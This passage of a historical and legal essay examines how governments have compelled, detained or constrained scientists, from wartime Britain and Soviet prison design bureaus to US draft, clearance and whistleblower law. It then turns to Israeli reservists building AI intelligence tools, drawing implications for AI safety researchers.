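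By the end of 1944 the Order covered about 8.6 million people. Between 1941 and 1945 officials received 6.9 million applications from workers to leave their jobs and granted nearly 5.5 million, or 79 per cent. These totals do not separate scientists from other workers, include the months after the war ended, and exclude workers who never applied because they expected a refusal. Even so, the high approval rate suggests that the Order worked more as a check on sudden departures than as a ban on quitting.

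### Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls

While the ministry was looking for radio experts, Britain was keeping two very able physicists, the Austrian Otto Frisch and the German-born Rudolf Peierls, out of secret radar work. Both were at the University of Birmingham, where Mark Oliphant's group was developing a powerful new source of radar waves. Officials treated the two men as enemy aliens, although Peierls became a British subject in early 1940. Oliphant sometimes brought Peierls a mathematical problem from the radar work as if it were an academic exercise.

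Frisch and Peierls had time for a subject that few people in Britain then thought urgent. Most physicists who had considered an atomic bomb assumed that it would need tons of uranium. Frisch asked how much it would need if somebody could separate out the rare isotope uranium-235. Using a formula Peierls had already worked out for the smallest amount that could sustain a chain reaction, they estimated less than a kilogram. This was far too low, since a bare sphere needs about 50 kilograms, but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a bomb.

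In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) described a "super-bomb" as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite and said it could probably destroy the centre of a large city. In an early piece of safety work, they also discussed the morality of using the bomb and warned that the wind would spread radioactive fallout, killing so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it.

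Oliphant passed the memorandum to Henry Tizard, a senior government scientist. The memorandum revived a uranium committee that was about to disband, and the British bomb project grew out of that committee's work. Officials then classified the memorandum and would not let its two authors see it again, according to the University of Birmingham's *Rudolf Peierls*. The two men had thought hardest about fallout, but for a time they had no say in the project they had started. Officials at first did not tell them what followed, and later invited them onto a subcommittee, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls*.

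The nationality bar kept Frisch and Peierls out of radar work, so they applied their talent to another military problem. Britain benefited only because they chose to give it the result. They could switch unusually easily because both could stay at the university and the new problem needed little more than pencil and paper. A researcher barred from a frontier lab today because of their nationality would also lose access to the lab's models and computers.

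The officials had some reason to worry about refugees. In 1941 Peierls recruited another German, Klaus Fuchs, who later spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos. But nationality did not reliably predict loyalty, since Hall and Greenglass, who also spied there, were American.

### The Soviet prison design bureaus

The Soviet government made some engineers do war work as prisoners. The secret police ran design bureaus, known as *sharashki*, staffed by people they had arrested. Around 1930, the imprisoned aircraft designers Nikolai Polikarpov and Dmitry Grigorovich led a team that produced a fighter. The system grew much larger after the mass arrests of 1937 and 1938.

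The police arrested Andrei Tupolev, the Soviet Union's leading aircraft designer, in October 1937. They later put him to work in a prison design bureau and asked him to list the specialists he needed. According to a memoir by Leonid Kerber, one of his engineers, Tupolev feared that naming free men would get them arrested, so he tried to name only people who were already prisoners.

The police arrested Sergei Korolev, a rocket engineer, in June 1938. He nearly died at a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far north-east, before they moved him to Tupolev's bureau in 1940. In 1942 they sent him to another prison bureau to work on rocket engines, and in 1944 they freed him. He later led the team that launched the first satellite.

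Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki* describes the arrests as a way to use experts whom the Bolsheviks needed but did not trust. The police accused engineers trained before the revolution of sabotage and then made them work as prisoners. This explanation fits Polikarpov better than Korolev, who trained after the revolution. If the police had wanted Korolev for his skills, they probably would not have sent him to dig for gold. More likely, they swept him up in the purge and other officials found a use for him afterwards.

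Officials chose the projects and could change them abruptly. In 1940 they gave Vladimir Petlyakov's team of prisoners 45 days to turn a high-altitude fighter into a dive bomber. Prisoners in the bureaus had proper beds and far better food than prisoners in the camps, but the main reward was release. Petlyakov went free in 1940 and Tupolev in July 1941. A prisoner who refused to work could expect to go back to the camps.

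Soviet factories built more than 11,000 of Petlyakov's bombers, and few historians dispute that the prison bureaus produced useful weapons. It is much harder to show that imprisonment helped. Tupolev and Petlyakov had designed successful aircraft before their arrests, and Tupolev kept doing so for decades after his release. Historians increasingly study the bureaus as part of Soviet science and engineering as a whole, which makes it harder to credit imprisonment for the bureaus' work. The purge also destroyed expertise. In January 1938 the police shot Ivan Kleimenov and Georgy Langemak, who had run the rocket institute where Korolev worked.

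Much of what historians know about daily life in the bureaus comes from survivors such as Kerber. Engineers who died in Kolyma left no memoirs, and the police kept their files secret for decades. The surviving evidence therefore makes the system look more productive than it was, and its prisoners luckier than they were.

### Pyotr Kapitsa

Soviet scientists outside prison could not freely leave the country either. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa had worked in Cambridge since 1921, and the university had built a laboratory for his experiments. He kept his Soviet citizenship and visited home almost every summer. In late September 1934, as he prepared to return to England, officials told him he could not go, according to Kozhevnikov's *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (1991), which draws on Kapitsa's own papers.

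Nobody has established exactly why the Soviet Union detained Kapitsa. He suspected three reasons: a false report that he was doing war work in England, the refusal of another Soviet physicist, George Gamow, to come home, and his own value in a future war. The New York Review of Books also suggests that Stalin may have been retaliating for Gamow's refusal. Nikita Khrushchev later recalled that Stalin made the decision himself, but Kozhevnikov found no document to confirm it. Kozhevnikov sees the detention as part of a wider Soviet retreat from foreign contacts.

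The Soviet state lost two years of Kapitsa's research by detaining him. The government made him director of a new institute in Moscow and bought equipment from Cambridge, but he could not resume experiments until the autumn of 1936. About a year later he discovered that liquid helium can flow without friction. He refused to tell the Soviet press that he had stayed by choice, and he wrote frank letters to Stalin and other leaders. His appeals helped free the physicist Lev Landau after a year in prison.

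In August 1945 the Soviet government put Lavrentiy Beria, who had long run the secret police, in charge of a committee to build an atomic bomb. Kapitsa was one of two scientists on it. On 3 October he complained to Stalin about Beria's rudeness and asked to resign. In a second letter, on 25 November, he compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. He objected that he felt responsible for the project but had "no power to do things my way", and proposed that administrators' orders should need a scientist's signature, which would have let scientists veto unsound orders. Stalin released him from the committee in December but did not adopt the proposal.

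After Stalin's death a story spread that Kapitsa had refused to work on nuclear weapons, as in JTA's *Dr. Kapitsa, Famed Jewish Scientist, Reported Now Free in Russia*. Kozhevnikov draws a different conclusion from Kapitsa's letters to Stalin, which criticise the project's management and ask for quicker and cheaper ways to build the bomb. He suspects that Kapitsa wanted more control over the project. The letters are much better evidence than the rumour, but they cannot rule out a moral objection, which Kapitsa would have had good reason to hide from Stalin.

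Kapitsa lost the directorship of his institute in August 1946, officially because of failings in his work on industrial oxygen. Kozhevnikov thinks Beria probably arranged it, though the evidence is circumstantial and many files on the bomb project were still secret when he wrote. Kapitsa moved to his country house because his Moscow home was on the institute's grounds, and he held university posts until January 1950, apart from a few months in 1947. JTA's report also says, incorrectly, that he was under house arrest until after Stalin's death. He appealed for his old position after Beria's fall in 1953 and became director again in 1955.

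### Assignment, quitting and refusal

Ordinary workers could get permission to leave their jobs more easily in Britain than in the Soviet Union, although the two countries' rules looked similar on paper. A Soviet decree of June 1940 made it a crime to quit without permission, and another that October let officials transfer engineers between enterprises. A Soviet director could release a worker on only a few grounds, such as illness or a place to study, while British officials approved about four in five applications to leave.

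The penalties differed even more. A British worker who defied an order risked a fine or a short prison sentence, while a Soviet worker who quit faced two to four months in prison or, in the arms industry from December 1941, five to eight years in a camp.

A British chemist who wanted to leave an essential job could also put the case to a board that included a workers' representative, whether or not the chemist was famous. Kapitsa had no such board. He could be rude to ministers because Stalin found him useful, but he still lost his institute after making an enemy of Beria. Korolev, who was not yet famous, wrote to Stalin in 1940 to protest his innocence but remained a prisoner for four more years.

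## What the law lets a state demand and a researcher refuse

An American AI researcher can refuse much more than Korolev or Kapitsa could, but often only because Congress has not used powers it has. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, but it does not stop Congress from drafting people for war. The Supreme Court has also let the government vet former officials' writings, withdraw security clearances and cancel passports.

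### Declining a task

In *Butler v. Perry* (1916), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Florida law that made able-bodied men work on the roads for six days a year unless they paid $3 or sent a substitute. Butler challenged the law after a county judge sentenced him to 30 days in jail for not turning up. The Court held that the Thirteenth Amendment covered forced labour "akin to African slavery" and left people's duties to the state intact. It relied on "ancient usage" and described the duty narrowly, as a reasonable amount of work near a man's home.

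A government lawyer could cite *Butler* to defend an order requiring an AI engineer to spend a week helping repair a failing power grid. The ruling would be much weaker support for a year's compulsory work on a weapons system, because such work resembles no old custom.

Two years later the Court considered the military draft in *Arver v. United States*. Congress had required men aged 21 to 30 to register for service in the First World War, and six men convicted of failing to register appealed. *Selective Draft Law Cases* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington) explains that the question was new to the justices because nobody had appealed the state rulings on the Civil War draft. They unanimously upheld the law. Chief Justice White reasoned that the Constitution lets Congress raise armies, and that a power the government cannot enforce is not really a power. He barely argued the Thirteenth Amendment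 point. *Selective Draft Law Cases Arver v. United States* (Mahoney, 1986) quotes his remark that he could not see how a citizen's "supreme and noble duty" to defend the nation could be involuntary servitude.

*Arver* clearly allows Congress to draft a researcher and assign them to an Army AI unit. It is much less clear that Congress could order a civilian to keep working at a private lab, because such an order does not raise an army. The 1945 labour bill failed, so no court had to decide the question. In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), the Supreme Court gave jury service, military service and road work as examples of duties the government may compel, and a job at a private company is not much like any of them.

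A draftee can claim exemption from combat as a conscientious objector only if he opposes what the draft statute calls "war in any form". Guy Gillette said he would fight to defend the United States but not in Vietnam, which he thought was an unjust war, and he refused induction. Louis Negre, a Catholic soldier with orders for Vietnam, asked for a discharge on similar grounds. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against both men, eight to one. Justice Thurgood Marshall thought that draft boards could not fairly judge objections to a particular war, because those objections might rest on politics and change with events.

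Most AI researchers who object to military work would probably be in Gillette's position. A researcher who would defend a hospital network from hackers but would not train a targeting model objects to a use of the technology, which the exemption does not cover. A pacifist would have a stronger claim, whether based on moral or religious beliefs, but would still have to serve. The government could assign the pacifist to a noncombatant military post or to two years of civilian work that it considered useful to the nation. In principle, the civilian work could include testing AI models.

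None of these rulings protects an employee from their own employer. A lab can usually dismiss an employee who declines to work on a military contract.

### The present draft law

Male citizens and most male immigrants must register with the Selective Service System, the agency that would run a draft, between the ages of 18 and 26. At the end of 2025, 14.9 million of these men, or 78.7 per cent, were registered, according to the agency's *Annual Report to the Congress of the United States* (2026). Women and men on temporary visas such as the H-1B do not have to register. The Supreme Court upheld the exemption for women in 1981, largely because the military then kept them out of combat, as *Could the US Bring Back the Draft?* (2026) explains. Failing to register is a felony that carries up to five years in prison, according to Roll Call's *Automatic draft registration recruiting tweaks included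 in NDAA* (2025). It can also make a man ineligible for a security clearance.

The president cannot start a draft without Congress. A clause in the U.S. Code's *Repeals; appropriations; termination date* (2023) bans inductions after 1 July 1973, except of men whose deferments have since ended. The rest of the draft law is still in force. If Congress amended the clause, the president could induct men for 24 months "whether or not a state of war exists", under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. A lab could keep paying a drafted employee's salary.

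The statute also still ties deferments to jobs, a link that worried young scientists in the 1940s. The president may defer people whose research the country needs, but each deferment depends on the individual's circumstances and lapses when the reason for it ends. Under the U.S. Code, a deferment also extends a man's liability for the draft from age 26 to 35. If Congress revived the draft, a 24-year-old who got a deferment for work at a frontier lab could be drafted if he left at any point in the next 11 years.

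Congress last changed registration in December 2025, when it told the agency to register men automatically from other federal records, starting on 18 December 2026. The change adds names to the list but does not restore the power to draft anyone. Most states already register men when they apply for a driving licence, according to ABC News' *What to know about the automatic system to register young men* (2026). The agency sent draft rules to the White House in March 2026 but withdrew them on 23 July. In *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for 'Automatic' Draft Registration*, Hasbrouck (2026), a campaigner who went to prison in the 1980s for organising resistance to registration, attributes the withdrawal to the draft's unpopularity during a war with Iran, though neither the agency nor the White House had given a reason. By 27 November the agency had not published details of the programme,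 according to COMD's *Automatic Registration for a Military Draft?!* (2026), a flyer from another anti-draft group.

### Drafting people for their skills

A draft lottery among young men would be a poor way to find AI experts. In September 1950, early in the Korean War, Congress instead ordered a special registration of doctors, dentists and related specialists, and let the government draft them up to the age of 50 for as long as 21 months. Those who volunteered as reserve officers got extra pay and avoided the risk of being drafted as enlisted men. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Selective Service System and Draft Registration* (2021), a national committee also worked with states and towns to protect places that had few doctors.

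Congress extended the doctors' draft twice and let it expire in 1957, after objections from the American Medical Association. The military had meanwhile begun to let young doctors finish their training before they served, which appealed to them because they might otherwise be drafted sooner. About two-thirds of the physicians who served between 1950 and 1973 came through the draft or this arrangement.

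Drafted specialists had little say over their work. In *Orloff v. Willoughby* (1953), a psychiatrist drafted under the 1950 law objected that the Army would not make him an officer after he refused to say whether he had been a Communist. The Supreme Court accepted that the Army had to use him in medicine, but it would not review his rank or particular duties. An alignment researcher drafted under a similar law might be able to insist on AI work, but probably not on safety work.

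Such a law would be harder to write for AI. Officials could identify doctors by their licences, but no authority licenses alignment researchers, so Congress would have to define the occupation before it could draft anyone from it. Critics might also object, as opponents of a nurses' draft did in 1945, that the government may not single people out by their expertise. The House passed the nurses' bill 347 to 42, but it never became law.

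Officials are still interested in the idea. In January 2026 the Selective Service System rehearsed a draft for a war that began with a blockade, apparently of Taiwan by China. Responsible Statecraft's *Selective Service war gaming a 'special skills' draft*, which draws on documents the agency released, lists cyber security specialists, robotics operators, computer network technicians, welders and divers among those who could be called first. The list does not mention AI researchers. The agency's only skills draft with a legal basis is a standby plan for health workers, which covers men and women under 45. A national commission voted against a wider skills draft, partly because some members doubted that it would be fair.

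A 34-year-old American man who works on alignment at a lab in San Francisco registered at 18, and his liability for the draft ended when he turned 26. If Congress lifted the ban on inductions and changed nothing else, the government could not draft him without his consent. Liability extends to 35 for medical specialists and men with deferments, but he is not a medical specialist and has never had a deferment, since the government has not granted any in his adult life. A woman in the same job would never have been liable.

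The present draft does not cover either of them, so Congress would have to pass a new law like that of 1950, with a higher age limit and a definition that included their work. If that law put them in the armed forces, the courts would probably uphold it against a constitutional challenge, on the reasoning in *Arver*.

### Resigning

The Supreme Court has protected the right to quit more firmly than the right to avoid service. According to an annotated text of the *Thirteenth Amendment*, the Court's early opinions described the amendment as covering Mexican peonage, a system of working off debts. In 1943 a Florida court sentenced James Pollock to a $100 fine, or 60 days in jail if he could not pay, after he took a $5 advance and did not do the work. State law treated his failure to work as evidence that he had meant to cheat his employer. The Supreme Court struck down the law 7–2 in *Pollock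 v. Williams* (1944). Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a worker's usual defence against bad treatment was "the right to change employers", and that an employer had little reason to improve conditions for people who could not leave. The soldiers at Los Alamos had just been in that position under their first commander.

The researcher can resign from his lab at any time. If he has signed a three-year contract, the lab may be able to claim money from him or cancel shares he has not yet earned, but a court will not order him to return to work. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, also refuses to enforce most agreements not to join a competitor.

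Jackson accepted that forced labour might be lawful in "some special circumstances", and gave road work as an example. Congress could rely on that remark if it passed a labour law for an AI emergency. A court would be more likely to accept an order that kept a few people at work for two weeks to contain a dangerous model than one that stopped a whole company's staff from resigning. The DPA, the 1950 law on directing private industry, could not be used for this, because its power to compel contracts expressly excludes employment contracts. Soldiers have no right to quit under *Pollock*, and a researcher who accepts a reserve commission also takes on military duties.

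### Speaking out and losing a clearance

Frank Snepp worked for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in Saigon and had agreed to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a critical account of the American evacuation, without submitting it to the agency for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still gave the government everything he had earned from the book. Three justices dissented, partly because the majority had ruled without hearing oral argument.

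A safety researcher who signs a similar agreement to test models for an intelligence agency might have a lifelong duty to submit articles about that work for review. Reviewers are supposed to remove only classified material, but even a few months' delay matters because a new model can make a finding obsolete. A colleague who never signs has no such duty to the government, though they have probably signed a confidentiality agreement with the lab.

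The government can also withdraw a clearance, as it did with Oppenheimer. After the war he chaired the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme. In 1949 they recommended against a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered one anyway. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953. Kenneth Nichols, the former colonel who had forwarded Szilard's petition to Groves, was now the commission's general manager and signed the charges. He cited Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives, a false story Oppenheimer had told security officers in 1943, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

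A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. His lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets, while the government's lawyer could use documents that the defence had not seen. The FBI was listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. Edward Teller, who had championed the hydrogen bomb, testified that he would prefer to see public matters "in other hands". The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the decision four to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract ran out.

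Oppenheimer had admitted lying to security officers, which any government would take seriously. The commissioners said that his advice on the hydrogen bomb was not the reason for their decision. But the board's majority had held his lack of enthusiasm for the weapon against him, so other scientists could reasonably conclude that giving unwelcome advice was dangerous. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm cancelled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

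He could not have expected much help from the courts, and the Supreme Court later made their limited role explicit. The Navy denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, who worked at a submarine base in Washington State, citing his criminal record and past drinking, and then dismissed him. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Court held 5–3 that the board that reviews federal dismissals could not second-guess the clearance decision. The majority wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that predicting who might betray a secret is a job for the executive branch.

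An AI evaluator who lost a clearance would normally get written reasons and a chance to reply within the agency. Judges might check whether officials had followed the procedure, but usually would not decide whether the revocation was justified. Lower courts disagree about how far *Egan* also blocks claims that the government withdrew a clearance to punish someone for their opinions. This uncertainty matters for safety work because an evaluator may have to tell an agency that a model it wants to use is dangerous.

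### Leaving the country

In the 1950s the State Department denied passports to people who would not swear that they were not Communists. The painter Rockwell Kent and the psychiatrist Walter Briehl refused to swear and sued the department. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled for them five to four. The majority described travel as part of the liberty the Constitution protects, but decided the case on the narrower ground that Congress had not authorised the department to deny passports over people's beliefs.

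Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, lost a similar case in 1981. He was living in West Germany and had announced a campaign to expose the agency's officers around the world. The State Department revoked his passport, and in *Haig v. Agee* the Court upheld the revocation by seven votes to two. It held that the department could act without a prior hearing when a citizen's activities abroad were likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy.

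An American alignment researcher can therefore take a holiday, attend a conference or move to London without asking permission. They should not lose their passport for holding unpopular views about AI. But if they planned to hand a lab's model weights to a foreign government, officials could cite *Agee* to justify revoking it. The case offers less support if officials merely fear what a researcher knows, since Agee himself had already begun to reveal names.

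The government can also restrict Americans' work abroad while leaving them free to travel. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping to develop or produce certain advanced chips in China. Some Americans at Chinese chip companies soon stopped working. A similar rule for AI labs could make a foreign job unlawful even for someone with a valid passport.

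### International limits

The 1930 Convention 29 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, defines forced labour as work that someone has not volunteered for and does under threat of a penalty. The definition excludes compulsory military service if the work is "of a purely military character". That exception easily covers a conscript who defends an army's network, but probably not one whom the army sends to improve a company's commercial chatbot.

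The convention also exempts work compelled in emergencies such as war, fire or flood, and in other events that endanger all or part of the population. ILO experts interpret this narrowly, expecting the threat to be sudden and the compulsion to last no longer than the threat requires. An AI system that was shutting down hospitals would probably qualify, but a government's wish to stay ahead of a rival's labs over the next decade would not. The United States has never ratified Convention 29, but has ratified a later ILO convention that bans forced labour as a means of economic development or as punishment for political views. China ratified both in 2022.

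Article 8 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, bans forced labour but allows military service, alternative service for conscientious objectors, and compulsory work in an emergency that threatens the community. Article 12 gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, but governments may restrict that right by law when national security makes it necessary. In 1999 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, wrote that a state may not stop someone from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. A travel ban on everyone who has worked on a frontier model would be hard to reconcile with that view.

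In a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, article 4 lets a government suspend some of these rights, as far as the situation strictly requires. It can suspend the ban on forced labour and the right to leave, the two that matter most to a researcher in a crisis, but never the ban on slavery and servitude.

Enforcement is also weak. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992 but declared that its main articles would not take effect in American courts without further legislation, so a researcher in San Francisco would get more practical help from *Pollock*. A researcher in Hangzhou could not bring a claim under the covenant, because China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

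### Whistleblowers and classified facts

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers among lab staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish them for reporting a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

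Suppose a red-teamer finds that a model will help users make a biological weapon, and her managers plan to release it anyway. Under California's SB 53, she can tell the attorney general, and she can sue if the lab fires her for it. The law does not protect her if she goes to a newspaper. It may not protect an engineer on another team who notices the same problem, because assessing such risks is not part of his job. He would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

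SB 53 is least useful when a state makes a claim on researchers. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity, so it might not protect a researcher who reports concerns about how the military is using a model. A separate federal law protects employees of defence contractors who tell Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within, about serious wrongdoing or danger connected with a contract. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting employees and contractors who report AI security flaws or dangers to public safety, even where no specific law forbids the conduct.

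None of this lets an employee give classified facts to someone without a clearance. A state attorney general's staff and the employee's own lawyer may lack one. Disclosing such facts to them can be a crime, and American courts have not accepted a defence that the disclosure served the public. The restriction has a sound purpose, since a report explaining how to defeat a military model's safeguards could help an enemy do it.

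A cleared researcher who works for an intelligence agency can instead take an "urgent concern" to its inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. Federal law forbids officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a proper report. Szilard had no such route in 1945, but the route depends on inspectors general whom the president can remove. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's.

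## Software and AI workers in Israel, Ukraine and Russia at war

The American government would need a new law from Congress to call up a 34-year-old AI researcher, but Israel already has such a law. It conscripts most Jewish citizens at 18, and many remain liable for reserve duty until about 40, while they build civilian careers. After Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking some 250 hostages, the army mobilised its reserves, and thousands of programmers left commercial jobs for military ones. Ukraine and Russia mostly let such workers stay in their civilian jobs, provided they remained with approved employers.

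### The call-up in Israeli technology companies

In the last quarter of 2023, reserve duty kept 28,000 Israeli technology workers, or 7 per cent of the sector, away from their jobs, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *The State of High-Tech* (2024). In a normal quarter, several hundred are absent for this reason. About 60 per cent of the absent reservists worked in research and development, compared with 49 per cent of all technology staff, so almost one in ten of the sector's research and development workers were away. Fewer than 6 per cent of the absent reservists were women. By the first two months of 2024, the number of absent reservists had dropped below 12,000.

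Those figures come from an official labour survey, and companies' own reports were gloomier. When the Israel Innovation Authority (2023) surveyed about 500 firms in October 2023, 70 per cent said the call-up had disrupted their operations, as did 80 per cent of the multinationals. The agency warned that firms in trouble had more reason to reply. A year into the war, the industry association IATI surveyed about 80 human resources managers, and 45 per cent said that more than a tenth of their staff had served in the past year (*The State of Israeli High Tech*, 2024).

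Repeated call-ups may have done more damage than the totals suggest. The chief technology officer of a cyber security company told the Israel Innovation Authority that for six months the army had kept recalling employees as soon as they settled back in. Another conflict caused more absences in March 2026. The Authority's *High-Tech Survey Amidst the War* (2026) found that 48 per cent of companies were missing more than a quarter of their staff, though the absentees included parents whose children's schools had closed. Some 42 per cent of companies reported significant delays in development, and 31 per cent were considering moving work abroad.

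Israel's high-tech sector as a whole grew by 1.8 per cent in the first half of 2024 while the national economy shrank, even though its rate of reserve duty was twice that of other sectors, according to *The contribution of Israel's high-tech sector to economic resilience and macroeconomic performance*. But a company can keep up its output by testing less, and nobody measured whether Israeli firms did that or how the call-up affected AI safety research. Few of the 28,000 were frontier researchers, and much of the industry makes business software, cyber security products and financial technology. If an army called up safety staff from the four labs in Olson's count at the same rate as Israel called up research and development workers, the labs would lose about 33 of 373 people.

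### AI tools in Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's largest intelligence unit and intercepts phone calls, text messages and emails. It set up a team to explore generative AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the team made little progress at first. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model, and existing models handled the formal Arabic of newspapers much better than the dialects people speak on the phone.

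The war gave the unit access to experts. According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, an investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call and the Guardian, the unit sought out Israelis who had worked on language models at Google, Meta and Microsoft, and some joined as reservists. Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli language model developer AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees worked on the project during reserve duty. A security source said they brought knowledge previously "accessible only to a very exclusive group of companies worldwide".

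The experts gave the army some of what OpenAI had declined to provide. It is less clear how much the army relied on compulsion. +972 Magazine says that the unit recruited the experts and that they enlisted, so some probably volunteered, as the technology executives in the US Army's Detachment 201 did. It is also not known how many experts joined, or whether any had worked on their companies' most capable models.

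One source said the unit trained its model on 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations among Palestinians. Training was still under way in the second half of 2024, and +972 Magazine could not establish whether the army had deployed the model. *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*, Ynet's summary of a New York Times investigation based on interviews with nine Israeli and American security officials, describes an Arabic chatbot already in use. Analysts used it to gauge reactions across the Arab world after Israel killed the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah in September 2024. If this was the same model, the unit took about a year to turn the reservists' expertise into a working tool.

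Other tools reached the battlefield much faster. Israel had developed an audio system a decade earlier but had never used it in the field. Unit 8200's engineers added AI to it, and the army used it to estimate where the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari was when he made phone calls. An airstrike killed him on 31 October 2023, 24 days after the Hamas attack. Human rights groups later reported that the strike also killed more than 125 civilians. Ynet also describes facial recognition software that matched blurred images to names. It credits many of the new tools to collaboration between the unit and people from Google, Microsoft and Meta at an innovation hub called the Studio, but does not say which tools reservists built.

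The chatbot missed modern slang and sometimes returned pictures of pipes when analysts wanted weapons. Intelligence officers who knew the dialects had to help refine it. The facial recognition system at crossings inside Gaza worked poorly on covered faces, and soldiers arrested and questioned people it had wrongly identified as suspects.

Some insiders worried more about what the army would do with an accurate tool. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the pressing problem in the West Bank was how many arrests language models made possible, since a vague suspicion was often enough to detain someone without trial. One said a division commander might simply want 100 arrests a month. Another said he could follow human rights activists or monitor Palestinian building work. Goshen saw clear benefits for intelligence agencies but warned that language models often give answers that make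 no sense.

The army replied that its use of any technological tool went through "a rigorous process led by professionals", but declined to answer specific questions. Earlier reporting by +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants, gives some reason to doubt that assurance. Sources put the system's error rate at 10 per cent and called human approval of its targets a "rubber stamp". Israel developed Lavender before the war, so the wartime reservists were not responsible for its faults. But it came from the same intelligence services, and suggests how little review a tool might get when commanders want targets quickly.

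Google said that some of its employees did reserve duty in various countries and that their work there "is not connected to Google". Meta and Microsoft declined to comment. If Google's description is right, its internal reviews of dangerous uses did not cover this work. An engineer who would normally take a concern to a company safety team had to take it to a commanding officer.

The army also bought AI from companies. Its use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times the level before the week of the October attack, according to an Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025). Companies can withdraw these services, but they have no such control over what their employees do on reserve duty. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli defence unit after the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinian phone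 calls on Microsoft's servers.

Israel's need was real, and some of the work served purposes that few people would object to. Intelligence officers later used the audio tool, together with maps of the tunnels under Gaza, to search for hostages, and two Israeli officials said the tool had become more accurate. People who had built language models at large companies were also well placed to know where such models fail. Nobody outside the unit knows whether commanders listened when they warned of those failures.

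### Refusal and protest in Israeli intelligence

In September 2014, soon after an earlier war in Gaza, 43 veterans of Unit 8200 told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in a letter that they would no longer take part in activity against Palestinians. According to Zitun's *IDF dismisses several intel reservists over refusenik letter*, they did not object to the unit's other work. Some told Israeli reporters that they had gathered private details about people's health and sexual preferences, which the military then used to recruit informers.

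The unit dismissed them in January 2015. The Irish Times' *Israeli army sacks reservists who refused to spy on Palestinians* quotes the commander's letter, which accused them of crossing "a red line", and their reply that the unit had removed them "as if it would remove the issues as well". JTA's *IDF dismisses reservist signers of refusal letter* also reports that the army ended the service of all 43, while Zitun says it dismissed only some. He adds that the army had recently called up only a small part of the group, and only for a few days, so it lost very little labour by dismissing them.

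Refusal became a much larger threat in 2023, when waves of reservists said they would stop serving in protest at the government's plan to weaken the courts. *Dissent against war grows in Israel's military* (Michaelis and Liebermann) says that nearly all of them reported for duty when the army called them after 7 October. A government under attack may therefore need less compulsion than it expects, even with people who have just threatened to refuse.

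In April 2025, about 950 current and former members of the air force published a letter calling for the return of the hostages, even if that meant stopping the war. A day later, more than 250 reservists and retirees from Unit 8200 published a similar letter. Neither group had refused to serve. Zitun and Ganot, in *Air Force reservists who signed letter against continuing war to be removed*, report that the army did not class the air force letter as refusal, because nobody who signed it had disobeyed an order. The army still said that active reservists who had signed could not continue to serve. An army official told the Associated Press that the signatories had broken the trust between commanders and subordinates (Mednick 2025, *Israel's military says air force reservists who condemned Gaza war will be*).

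According to Israel National News, more than 40 active reservists withdrew from the air force letter before it appeared, after the air force commander spoke to them and threatened to dismiss them. The army counted about 60 active reservists among those who signed. Most of the signatories were no longer serving, so they did not risk dismissal.

In June 2025, 41 officers and reservists from intelligence and cyber units refused to serve in the war. Their letter called the government's orders "clearly illegal", according to Polskie Radio's *Israeli intelligence officers refuse Gaza duty, call war 'illegal'* (2025). They did not publish their names. Some said they would refuse openly and others quietly, which makes refusal hard to count. DW reported that many reservists were not reporting for duty, for various reasons, but that nobody outside the army had exact figures.

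Some of those who refused had at first been willing to serve. David, an intelligence reservist who appears in the London Review of Books' *Kill Lists*, volunteered in October 2023 but signed a refusal letter with 41 others in 2024. He later condemned the mass bombing of Gaza and said commanders had not justified it with any political aim.

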